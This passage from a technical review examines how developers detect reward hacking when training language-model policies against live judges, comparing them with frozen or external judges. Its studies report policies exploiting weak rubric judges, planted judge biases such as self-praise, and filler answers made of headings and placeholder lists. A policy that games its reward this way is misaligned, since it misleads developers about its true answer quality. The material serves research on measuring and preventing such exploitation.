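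Differences in range don't cancel. If the live judge scores from 0 to 10 and the frozen judge from 1 to 5, any real improvement will tend to widen the gap. Converting both to a common scale corrects for the difference in official range, but two judges can still use the same range differently. Suppose the frozen judge scores most answers between 4 and 6, and its score rises by half a point whenever the live judge's rises by one. If an improvement raises the live judge's score by 2 points, the gap widens by 1 point, even though the judges agree about which answers are better.

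A curved scale can be even more misleading. Let $q$ be an answer's quality from 0 to 1, and suppose the live judge's score is $10\sqrt{q}$ and the frozen judge's is $10q$. The two judges rank every possible set of answers identically. If all the answers have the same quality and it rises over the run, the scores are:

| Quality | Live judge | Frozen judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
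| 0.25 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.64 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

The gap widens and then narrows during steady improvement, with no exploitation and no change in either judge.

Score ceilings are probably the most common version of this problem, because a successful policy pushes scores towards the top. If the frozen judge already gives most answers full marks, its mean can barely rise, and further improvement appears only in the live score. If the live judge reaches its ceiling first, the gap narrows as the frozen score rises, which can hide exploitation. *EvoRS* reports that under a fixed scorer, answers get a narrower range of scores as training proceeds. Logging the share of answers with the top score would reveal a ceiling that isn't visible in the mean.

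Olsson and colleagues found a ceiling of this kind when they trained a generator on 70,000 hand-drawn pictures of apples. One of their fixed measures compared the generated drawings with real ones, using features that a network had learned from photographs of house numbers. That measure stopped improving at iteration 1,300, although the drawings continued to look better and the ratings based on the run's own discriminators kept rising. The gap between the two measures therefore widened while the drawings improved.

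The live judge's scale can also change partway through a run. EvoRS can revise its reward system every five training steps, for example by replacing a continuous score with a checklist or with deductions for specific flaws. These methods distribute scores differently over the same answers, so the mean can jump when the method changes. Before installing a proposed system, EvoRS scores the same recent answers with both the current and proposed systems. The proposed system has to correct the targeted failures without disturbing the scores of good answers or erasing the differences between answers to the same prompt. This test measures how the judge changes answer by answer, which is more informative than a difference in means.

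### Correcting for scale

The simplest correction is to standardize each judge's gain by dividing it by the standard deviation of that judge's scores for the starting policy's answers. Suppose this standard deviation is 2.0 for the original live judge and 1.2 for the frozen judge. The gains of 2.1 and 0.6 points then become 1.05 and 0.5 standard deviations. In the live judge's units, the frozen judge's gain is 1.0 point and the excess gain falls from 1.5 to 1.1, so about a quarter of the original excess came from the difference in range. Standardizing doesn't fix ceilings or curved scales. It also treats random noise in a judge's scores as part of the range, which makes an unsteady judge's gain look smaller.

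Win rates against fixed answers avoid most assumptions about the scale. The developer stores the starting policy's answers and counts how often each judge scores today's answer above the stored answer to the same prompt, with ties worth half. Only the order matters, so the judges with scores of $10\sqrt{q}$ and $10q$ would have identical win rates. If the original live judge preferred today's answers on 80% of prompts and the frozen judge on 60%, no stretching of either scale could account for the difference. Noise still could, since it pulls win rates towards 50%. Win rates also have a ceiling. Once today's answers beat the stored ones nearly every time, further changes in the answers barely change the win rate. Switching to stronger stored answers starts a new series that can't be compared with the old one.

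If both judges apply the same rubric, the developer can compare their decisions on each criterion. Yang and colleagues count a criterion as overclaimed when the training judge accepts it and the stronger judge rejects it, and as underclaimed in the opposite case. If all criteria have equal weight,

$$\text{gap} = \text{share overclaimed} - \text{share underclaimed}.$$

A 5-point gap could come from 5% overclaimed and none underclaimed, or from 20% overclaimed and 15% underclaimed. The judges would disagree seven times as often in the second case. In Yang and colleagues' detailed breakdown, the underclaimed share never exceeded 3.1%, so nearly all the disagreement was in one direction.

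A larger gap doesn't always come with a larger overclaimed share. Yang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with about 30% of the medical criteria randomly left out of each reward. Late in training, its gap was slightly larger than the ordinary policy's (50.7 points against 50.0), but its overclaimed share was smaller (53.2% against 57.6%). A developer looking only at the gap would have concluded that the change made no difference or did slight harm.

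For rubric judges, agreement on each criterion is probably the most useful of these measures, because it shows the developer which answers to read and what to look for. This comparison requires both judges to use the same rubric, so a system that rewrites its rubrics needs a fixed set for it. For judges that give one overall score, win rates are safer until they approach 100%.

### Why two judges can't show which one is wrong

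Suppose the developer has dealt with every problem of scale and excess gain is still 1.5. The developer can conclude that the live judge overrates the new answers by 1.5 points only if the frozen judge measured the improvement correctly.

Write $q(P)$ for the true mean quality of policy $P$'s answers, on the same scale as the scores, and $e(J,P)$ for judge $J$'s mean error, so that $s(J,P) = q(P) + e(J,P)$. The gap is then

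$$s(L_t,P_t) - s(F,P_t) = e(L_t,P_t) - e(F,P_t).$$

The true quality has cancelled. The gap measures the difference between two errors, and it would be the same whether the answers were excellent or terrible. Excess gain is likewise the growth in the original live judge's error minus the growth in the frozen judge's error. In the example, the original live judge recorded an improvement of 2.1 points and the frozen judge one of 0.6. Many different truths fit those scores:

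| True change in quality | Change in the original live judge's error | Change in the frozen judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| +0.6 | +1.5 | 0 |
| +2.1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| +3.0 | −0.9 | −2.4 |

If the true improvement is 0.6, the frozen judge is right and the policy has exploited the live judge. If it is 2.1, the live judge is right and the frozen judge missed most of the improvement. If quality fell by 0.5, both judges overrate the new answers and the gap understates the problem. A third judge would add another measurement, but its error would also be unknown. A majority vote helps only if the judges' errors are largely independent, and judges often make the same mistakes.

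The direction of the scores provides some evidence. As Yang and colleagues argue, a constant bias in the frozen judge can't make its scores fall while the live judge's scores rise, so the simplest innocent explanation for the gap is ruled out. The researchers acknowledge that the frozen judge's errors could change as the policy changes, so they also looked at the overclaimed criteria and the answers.

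The apple drawings show that this can happen. Another of Olsson and colleagues' fixed measures, a classifier score based on the same house-number photographs, was highest for the untrained generator and broadly declined during training, while the ratings from the run's own discriminators rose. That pattern usually suggests exploitation, but the researchers looked at the drawings and saw that they were getting better, so the fixed measure was wrong.

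Some experiments avoid the problem by deciding in advance which judge is right. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* replaces the human labellers with a much larger preference model, whose scores define quality within the simulation. A developer training a real policy has no such judge. A labelled benchmark like the one used for J-Zero is not a substitute, because a judge's accuracy on the benchmark may not carry over to the policy's new answers.

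The missing information is an independent estimate of how much the answers have improved. Suppose people grade the starting and current answers to 100 held-out prompts, without knowing which is which, and the change in grade has a standard deviation of 2.5 points across prompts. The standard error of the mean change is then 0.25 points, which is small enough to distinguish a true improvement of 0.6 from one of 2.1, provided the graders use the same scale and are reliable.

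## When the live judge stays fixed and only the policy changes

If the live judge never changes, any growth in the gap is excess gain, meaning the policy has improved more by the live judge's scores than by the external judge's. Researchers have run this experiment with several kinds of judge since 2022. Usually both scores rise at first, then the live score keeps rising while the external score levels off or falls.

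### Two preference models from one set of comparisons

Bai and colleagues wanted to know how long a preference model's scores stay trustworthy during training. The best test is to have people compare the policy's checkpoints, but that is slow and expensive, so they used external preference models trained on the other half of their human comparisons. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored each one with external preference models of the same seven sizes.

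The live and external scores agreed closely early in every run but diverged later, with the live score higher. Agreement was good up to about 150,000 training samples, and larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. The researchers think the cause of the divergence is a shortage of data. A preference model is trained on few excellent answers, so its scores are least reliable at the top of the range, where training pushes the policy.

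This is a fairly weak external judge. Both preference models learned from the same crowdworkers, so they differ mainly in which comparisons landed in each half. The gap reflects errors from limited sampling but not bad habits the crowdworkers shared, and Bai and colleagues caution that the two models may fail together.

They also noticed that the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. This is expected when the policy has changed only a little, because the reward then grows in proportion to the change, while KL grows with the square of the change. Later work therefore often measures how far a policy has moved by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

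### The rise and fall of the gold score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter preference model, the gold model, and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained smaller live judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a policy against each one while tracking the gold score.

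They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training at all: the policy writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest live score. Choosing this way moves the policy's output by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The gold score's gain over the starting policy followed a different curve in each case:

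$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the live judge. Broadly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains wear off. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Setting their slopes to zero gives the turning points:

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
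|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha / \beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ in a reinforcement learning run, the gold score peaks at $d \approx 4.5$, 1.8 standard deviations above its starting value. By $d \approx 12.2$ the gold score has fallen back to its starting value, although the live score has risen throughout.

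Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the live score, so their work doesn't provide one for the gap either.

Two different mechanisms widen the gap in these experiments, and only one of them makes the answers worse. The harmless one is noise. Suppose the live score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed. A policy that seeks high live scores will find answers that are good and also answers with lucky errors. The expected gain in quality is then a fixed fraction of the gain in live score:

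$$\text{gain in quality} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})} \times \text{gain in live score}.$$

If the variance of the error is a third of the variance of quality, the fraction is 0.75. A 2-point rise in the live score then means a 1.5-point rise in quality and a half-point gap. The gap widens as long as the policy improves, so stopping the run because of it would be a mistake.

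Noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy writing answers unlike those the live judge was trained on. For example, a judge trained on ordinary answers might learn that longer ones are better, which is true up to a point. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, and the judge keeps rewarding added length after it stops helping.

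Larger live judges had smaller values of $\beta$, so the gains wore off more slowly. Policy size made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap as one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The gap between the live and gold scores can widen without the answers getting worse, so it is not a reliable measure of harm. This happened with a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting version. At any given distance from that version, the penalty gave the policy a higher live score but the same gold score. The researchers suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

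Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much the amount of preference data matters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the live judge and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed. Their formula fitted the measured gains closely, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%.

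The $\log M$ term appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the policy can't do better on average than to pick the best of the ones it has information about. The best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If data is the limit, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, a point that more data delays only slightly, moving the policy further brings no more improvement, so any further rise in the live score adds to the gap.

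### A panel of three judges

The experiments so far used preference models. Rubric judges might be harder to exploit, since they check an answer against explicit criteria instead of giving an overall impression. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using either a weak live judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The external judge was a panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The live judge and the panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions, so only the judging model differed.

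Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. When it was wrong, it was usually too generous. In science, it wrongly accepted about 20% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4%.

The researchers then measured what the policy was learning at each stage. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the live judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

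$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. If the live judge newly accepts 200 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 78 of them, the rate is 39%. Criteria on which the panel is split don't count as exploited, so the measure tends to understate exploitation.

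| Live judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the live score rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Under the strong judge, the two scores stayed close. The problem also occurred with larger policies. The medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters again started near 39% under the weak judge and rose by about 25 points.

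The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. Once the policy reliably satisfies the easy criteria, they stop producing new credits. If few answers truly meet the remaining criteria, a judge that makes mistakes at a constant rate will award a growing share of the new credits by mistake. The flat rates under the strong judge suggest that this isn't the main cause, but the effect would also be smaller under a judge that rarely gives undeserved credit.

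The kinds of mistake the live judge made hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain the live judge's error in each of 53,447 cases, then sorted the explanations. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35% it gave credit for something the answer implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted something on the right topic that wasn't the specific point required. The proportions were similar for both live judges, though the weak one made about seven times as many of these mistakes. As it trained, the policy apparently exploited the same weaknesses more often rather than finding new ones.

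HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provided a separate check on the medical runs. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to 1,000 of its prompts at every 50th step. The policy trained on the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained on the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. This makes it less likely that the panel's verdict was specific to its three members or to the training rubrics. The weak judge's policy lost only a quarter of its gain, however, and ended well above its starting point.

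Another check used no judge. The researchers gave the policy the rubric in its instructions, collected its answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. If training is working, this likelihood should rise as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the strong judge, it rose until the end of the run, but with the weak judge it stalled or fell partway through, around when the panel's score peaked.

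The evidence from human experts is thinner. Medical and science experts marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or not met. On macro-F1, a 0–100 measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. That supports trusting the panel over the weak judge. But the strong judge scored 80, within the panel members' range, so the expert labels are no basis for preferring either when the strong judge and the panel disagree. The 15–28% exploitation rates under the strong judge may partly be mistakes by the panel. The experts marked answers from older GPT-4 models, and the panel could be less accurate on answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge.

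### A peak at step 240

Yang and colleagues recorded in more detail what happens between the start and end of a run. Their live judge was also GPT-4o-mini, and their external judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both judges scored the policy's answers every 20 steps, using prompts and rubrics from benchmarks the policy hadn't trained on.

In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, both scores rose until about step 240, when the external score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the external score had declined, while the live score had climbed to 72% and the gap between them had grown from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the external score peaked near step 200 and fell by about 22 points by step 600.

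The researchers repeated the runs with smaller policies. The late figures here are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy size | Medicine: peak external score | Medicine: late external score | Medicine: late gap | Science: peak external score | Science: late external score | Science: late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
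| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 34.4 | 48.1 |

The size of the gap is a poor guide to how much the policy has deteriorated. For the largest policy, the late gap was slightly bigger in medicine than in science, yet the external score had fallen only 3 points from its peak in medicine and 17 in science. The 3-point figure probably slightly overstates the decline, because the peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements and is likely to be inflated by noise. A developer who saw only the gap could not have told the mild decline from the severe one. The external score is much more informative, particularly when it starts to fall.

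The smaller policies had larger gaps, which seems to conflict with the weak effect of policy size in the other experiments. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that the *increase* in exploitation was similar across policy sizes, whereas these gaps are levels, and a weaker policy may have started with a larger one.

The answers support the external judge's assessment in this case. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. In science, every late answer reached the length limit.

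Further evidence comes from rubric dropout, in which Yang and colleagues randomly leave criteria out of the reward, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer raises the reward every time. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's late external score from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. On the training prompts, the live judge's full-rubric scores changed by less than a point in both subjects, so they barely distinguished two science policies that the external judge scored 7 points apart.

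### Judges with a planted flaw

In all of these rubric experiments, the researchers had to infer what the live judge was getting wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaw themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, starts with an ordinary rubric judge and adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer has a chosen feature:

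$$\text{live score} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer has the feature} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The feature was certain words, a particular format, a phrase of blessing, or praise of the answer within the answer itself. The clean score serves as the frozen judge's score, so the gap is half the share of answers that have the feature. In these runs, a widening gap can only mean that more answers have the feature.

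The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on each of the four features in two subjects, instruction following and health. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two runs, it never found the feature, even though the bonus was available from the first step.

They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which both the gap and the use of the feature in high-scoring answers had passed set thresholds. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478. In the instruction-following runs, the policy began to exploit the favoured words at step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. This order matched how often each feature appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps. The favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, so ordinary training reinforced them along with the good work.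 Self-praise was more common in failures, so the policy took much longer to start exploiting it. With only six runs, this pattern is plausible but not established.

A narrow gap in the first few hundred steps is therefore weak evidence that a live judge is sound. The judge that rewarded self-praise was just as flawed at step 1 as at step 478. Once the policy found a flaw, its use of the feature increased by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the format, which the policy could produce only 66% of the time even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

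Exploiting the bonus had a cost on separate tests of the same skill:

| Policy | Instruction-following test | Health test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted flaw | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Trained with a bonus for a format | 27.3 | (no exploitation) |
| Trained with a bonus for blessings | (no exploitation) | 43.2 |

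Every policy that exploited a flaw did worse than the policy trained without one. Two of the health policies still ended slightly above their starting point, so a policy can improve while exploiting its judge. The loss then shows up only in comparison with a run that had a better judge.

CHERRL makes the measurement easier than it would be in practice. The clean and flawed judges use the same model, so any natural weakness in that model affects both scores and cancels out of the gap between them. The planted bonus is also large and all-or-nothing. Real biases are probably smaller and mixed together, and the policy may exploit them more gradually.

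### A run without drift

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* is a useful contrast because its task was mathematics, so an answer key could replace the external judge. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 100 steps on rewards from a 26-billion-parameter judge. The judge estimated the probability that each final answer was correct, without access to the key. Before training, the researchers adjusted these estimates to match the true rate of correct answers in 1,024 labelled examples from other models, and then kept the judge fixed.

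If the estimates are accurate, the average reward should equal the policy's accuracy. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below accuracy for the whole run. The policy's score on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly matching the 76.9% reached by training on the answer key. Training on random rewards reached 72.8%.

The experiment doesn't show whether the careful adjustment of the judge's estimates kept reward from overtaking accuracy. In another run, the researchers used a judge built on the same underlying model but read its probabilities in the ordinary way. That judge underrated the policy by more, between 0.09 and 0.13, but its reward didn't overtake accuracy either. The run may have been too short. The external scores in the rubric experiments peaked after 200 steps or more, and some of CHERRL's planted flaws stayed hidden for over 400. Steps aren't directly comparable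 between experiments with different batch sizes and learning rates, but 100 steps is a weak test. The judge was also the developer's own product, and each reward had only one training run.

The judge overrated the policy when the researchers trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed. The average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9 to 10% throughout training, so the judge had overrated answers to hard problems from the start, and the policy wasn't learning to exploit the error. A developer who measured the gap only at the end could have mistaken it for reward drift.

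### How far the set-ups limit the conclusion

The 2026 rubric experiments are not independent replications. Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang and colleagues share an author, and both groups include researchers at Scale AI. Both trained small Qwen models with GRPO on rubrics from the same collection, RubricHub, and both found their clearest divergence with GPT-4o-mini as the live judge. Their agreement shows that the effect recurs under those conditions. It is unclear how common the effect is elsewhere, especially since Mahmoud and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini because it was among the weakest judges they considered, and the two scores stayed close under the strong judge they tried.

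Most configurations also had only one training run. Yang and colleagues repeated one medical configuration, a 4-billion-parameter policy with rubric dropout, and the late external scores of the two runs were 23.1 and 26.2. The 1.9-point benefit of dropout in the largest medical run could therefore be chance, since it is smaller than the 3.1-point difference between these identical set-ups. The 7-point benefit and the 22-point fall in science are both much larger than that difference.

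These experiments are also limited by how they measured quality. Only the mathematics run compared the reward with known correct answers throughout training, and it showed no drift. All the runs that did show drift used another model's scores to track quality. Exploitation certainly happened in CHERRL, where the researchers had planted the flaw, and the empty templates in the science answers are hard to explain in any other way. But for open-ended medical and scientific questions, the estimates of how much quality fell and when it began to fall are only as accurate as the external judges' scores.

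## When the live judge is itself being trained

If the live judge stays fixed, only changes in the policy can widen the gap between its scores and the frozen judge's. If developers train the live judge too, the gap can also widen because the live judge has become more or less accurate. Using an early copy of the live judge as the frozen judge doesn't reveal which happened, because the gap between them shows only how much the live judge has changed.

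### Higher scores for unchanged answers

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a method for training a model to judge answers as well as write them. The model, which starts as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each answer eleven times, out of 5. It then compares its written judgements of the same answer in pairs and picks the more accurate one in each pair. The best and worst judgements form a training pair, just as high- and low-scoring answers do. The first two of four rounds trained both skills, and the last two trained only answering.

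The researchers also had different versions of the judge score one fixed set of answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The mean score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. Since the answers were the same, the whole rise came from changes in the judge.

The cause was probably the step in which the model compares its own judgements. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. Training on those choices teaches the judge to give high scores regardless of the answer.

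The judge didn't clearly get worse at ranking answers, however. The researchers compared its rankings with human rankings on 190 prompts, with about three answers each. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Version of the judge | Average rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Before the four rounds | 0.321 |
| After round 1 | 0.210 |
| After round 2 | 0.382 |
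| After round 3 | 0.329 |
| After round 4 | 0.326 |

With so few answers per prompt, each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so most of these differences could be noise. But the correlation was highest after round 2, when the scores had shifted upwards. The judge had become much more lenient without any sign of lasting damage to its rankings.

The shift did make the scores less useful. The researchers report that scores near the maximum made further improvements hard to detect and left the judge less able to tell answers apart.

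Meanwhile, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by a GPT-4 model, rose from 25.5% to 39.4% over the four rounds. An early copy of the live judge would probably have shown a gap of around half a point here. A developer who treated that gap as proof of failure would have stopped a successful run.

### A toy world with known quality

The judge clearly did get worse in Sarr's *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (2026). The policy writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, which gives $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible outputs. Each has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge. The policy and the judge are both small neural networks, and the judge's estimates of quality start out partly accurate. Because there are so few possible outputs, Sarr could calculate the policy's average quality and the judge's rank correlation with true quality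 exactly, without sampling.

In the basic set-up, the judge trains on the policy's outputs after every policy update. True quality rose in the first round and then almost stopped rising, but the judge's estimate of it kept rising until the end. The correlation between the judge's estimates and true quality fell, most steeply at the start. By the third round, the policy was producing nearly the same output every time, so it had little chance of finding anything better.

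Sarr also tried several changes to the way the judge trains:

| Judge during training | Final true quality | Final rank correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every policy update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Reset to its starting version at intervals | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Updated once per 10 policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
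| Updated once per 10, with some true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Corrected continuously with the truth | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Sarr doesn't report how the original judge would have scored the later outputs, but we can infer the probable result from the other findings. Once the policy was producing nearly the same output every time, the original judge's score could hardly change, while the live judge's score kept rising. A frozen early copy of the judge would therefore probably have shown a widening gap. That warning would have been correct, because the live judge was getting worse.

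Training on the frozen judge gave almost the same final quality as training on the deteriorating one, 1.610 against 1.594, so a steadier measure is not necessarily a better reward. A frozen judge keeps its original mistakes, and the policy can settle on an output that the judge overrates. The correlation also covers all 4,096 outputs, most of which a trained policy never produces, so a judge can rank the whole set fairly well and still be wrong about the few the policy does produce. This may be why the judge updated once per 10 policy updates led to much better outputs than the frozen judge despite a slightly lower correlation.

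The size of that advantage is uncertain. One of the five runs of the basic set-up got stuck at a much lower quality than the others. Averaging several judges avoided this and raised the mean to 1.747, but it didn't improve on the good runs. Up to half of the advantage of slow updates over the basic set-up could therefore come from avoiding bad runs. Sarr also tried three update schedules and reported the best one, which makes the result look somewhat better than a single attempt would. The experiment has no language or prompts, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does in language models.

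### Retraining the judge on fresh comparisons

Nothing outside the loop corrected the judge in Sarr's basic set-up. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studied judges trained on new labels in every round. The policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reference model, standing in for human labellers, marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter live judge on those labels, then trained the policy against it. They did this for four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration eight times.

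The best recipe pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each round. The gap between the live judge and the reference model narrowed over the rounds. In the first round, the reference score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting version passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

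Pooling also gives later judges more data, which would help even if the new answers were no more informative than the old ones. But judges trained only on the latest round's comparisons, with no increase in data, also did better than the first round's judge. Labels on the current policy's answers therefore seem to be useful in themselves, although pooling worked better.

A better judge didn't necessarily repair a policy that had already exploited an earlier judge. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, policies that had gone badly wrong were hard to recover. In one such configuration, the mean reference score stayed at or below zero throughout the third and fourth rounds.

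The average gap also didn't capture some of the remaining disagreement. When the researchers put both judges' scores on a common scale and compared the full distributions, they found that the distributions diverged again in every round once the policy had moved far enough from its starting version.

The gap between the live judge and an early copy, here the first round's live judge, would probably have widened over training, while the gap against the reference model narrowed. The study doesn't report the first-round judge's scores for later answers. But training selected the fourth-round policy's answers for high scores from the fourth-round judge, so the first-round judge would probably score them lower, even after a correction for the arbitrary zero point of each judge's scale. The widening gap would show that the live judge had changed, and the narrowing gap would show that it had improved.

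Meta used external checks of this kind when it developed the chat version of Llama 2 in 2023. Touvron and colleagues retrained their reward models as the policy changed, compared the results with a more general reward model and with GPT-4, and saw no divergence. This makes it less likely that the policy was exploiting quirks of Meta's own reward models, because the general model and GPT-4 would have had to share those quirks. We can't tell whether the retraining prevented divergence, because there was no parallel run with a fixed judge.

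### An updated judge as a teacher

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tested directly whether an updated judge teaches a policy better than an old one. As in EvoRubrics, a generator writes weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a frozen model checks the answers against them. But here the generator is first given eight answers from the current policy, so it can write criteria about the differences between them.

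Part of the generator's reward is for criteria that split the answers. If a share $v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion contributes in proportion to

$$v(1 - v).$$

The first part of the reward is highest when half the answers pass, and zero when all or none do. Reversing every verdict would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't depend on whether the better answers pass or fail. The second part therefore tests the criteria on other answers to the same prompt whose ranking is already known, and gives credit for putting them in the right order.

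The researchers trained the generator on the original policy's answers, used it to train the policy, and then updated the generator on the new policy's answers. They continued training the new policy with either the old or the updated generator, and the updated one gave better results on all four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers gave the old generator more training on the original policy's answers, its accuracy as a judge improved less and sometimes fell.

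Another language model graded the benchmarks, so the result depends partly on that model's judgement. Both generators used the same frozen model to check the criteria, and the researchers warn that a policy could learn to exploit the frozen model's preferences.

An old judge can become less useful without changing. In one example, the task was to estimate a hurricane's angular momentum. The untrained generator's criteria covered the right formula, step-by-step working and the requested format. Both candidate answers met them, so they tied at 15 points. After two updates, the generator's criteria covered how the answer had estimated the storm's mass, radius and speed of rotation. The better answer got 53 points and the other, which used an implausibly fast rotation, got 24.

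The gap against an early copy might even become negative in this system, though this is an inference, because the researchers don't report that comparison. Better answers would tend to meet nearly all of the old generator's broad criteria and score high. The updated generator produces criteria that only some of the answers meet, which holds the live score down. The live score could then fall below the early copy's score because the judge had become better at finding differences between answers. A developer could miss this change by watching only for a positive gap, or misread it by treating any large gap as damage.

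### A more accurate judge with a worse blind spot

A judge can also improve on most answers and get worse on a few important ones. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) studied programs that use a language model to shop in a simulated online store. Their judge is also a program, which extracts evidence from the record of a shopping attempt, gets an assessment from a language model and then adjusts the score. The researchers had a code-writing model revise this judge over 20 rounds, using clothing purchases with known rewards. They then froze the judge and used it to guide improvements to shopping programs for other kinds of product.

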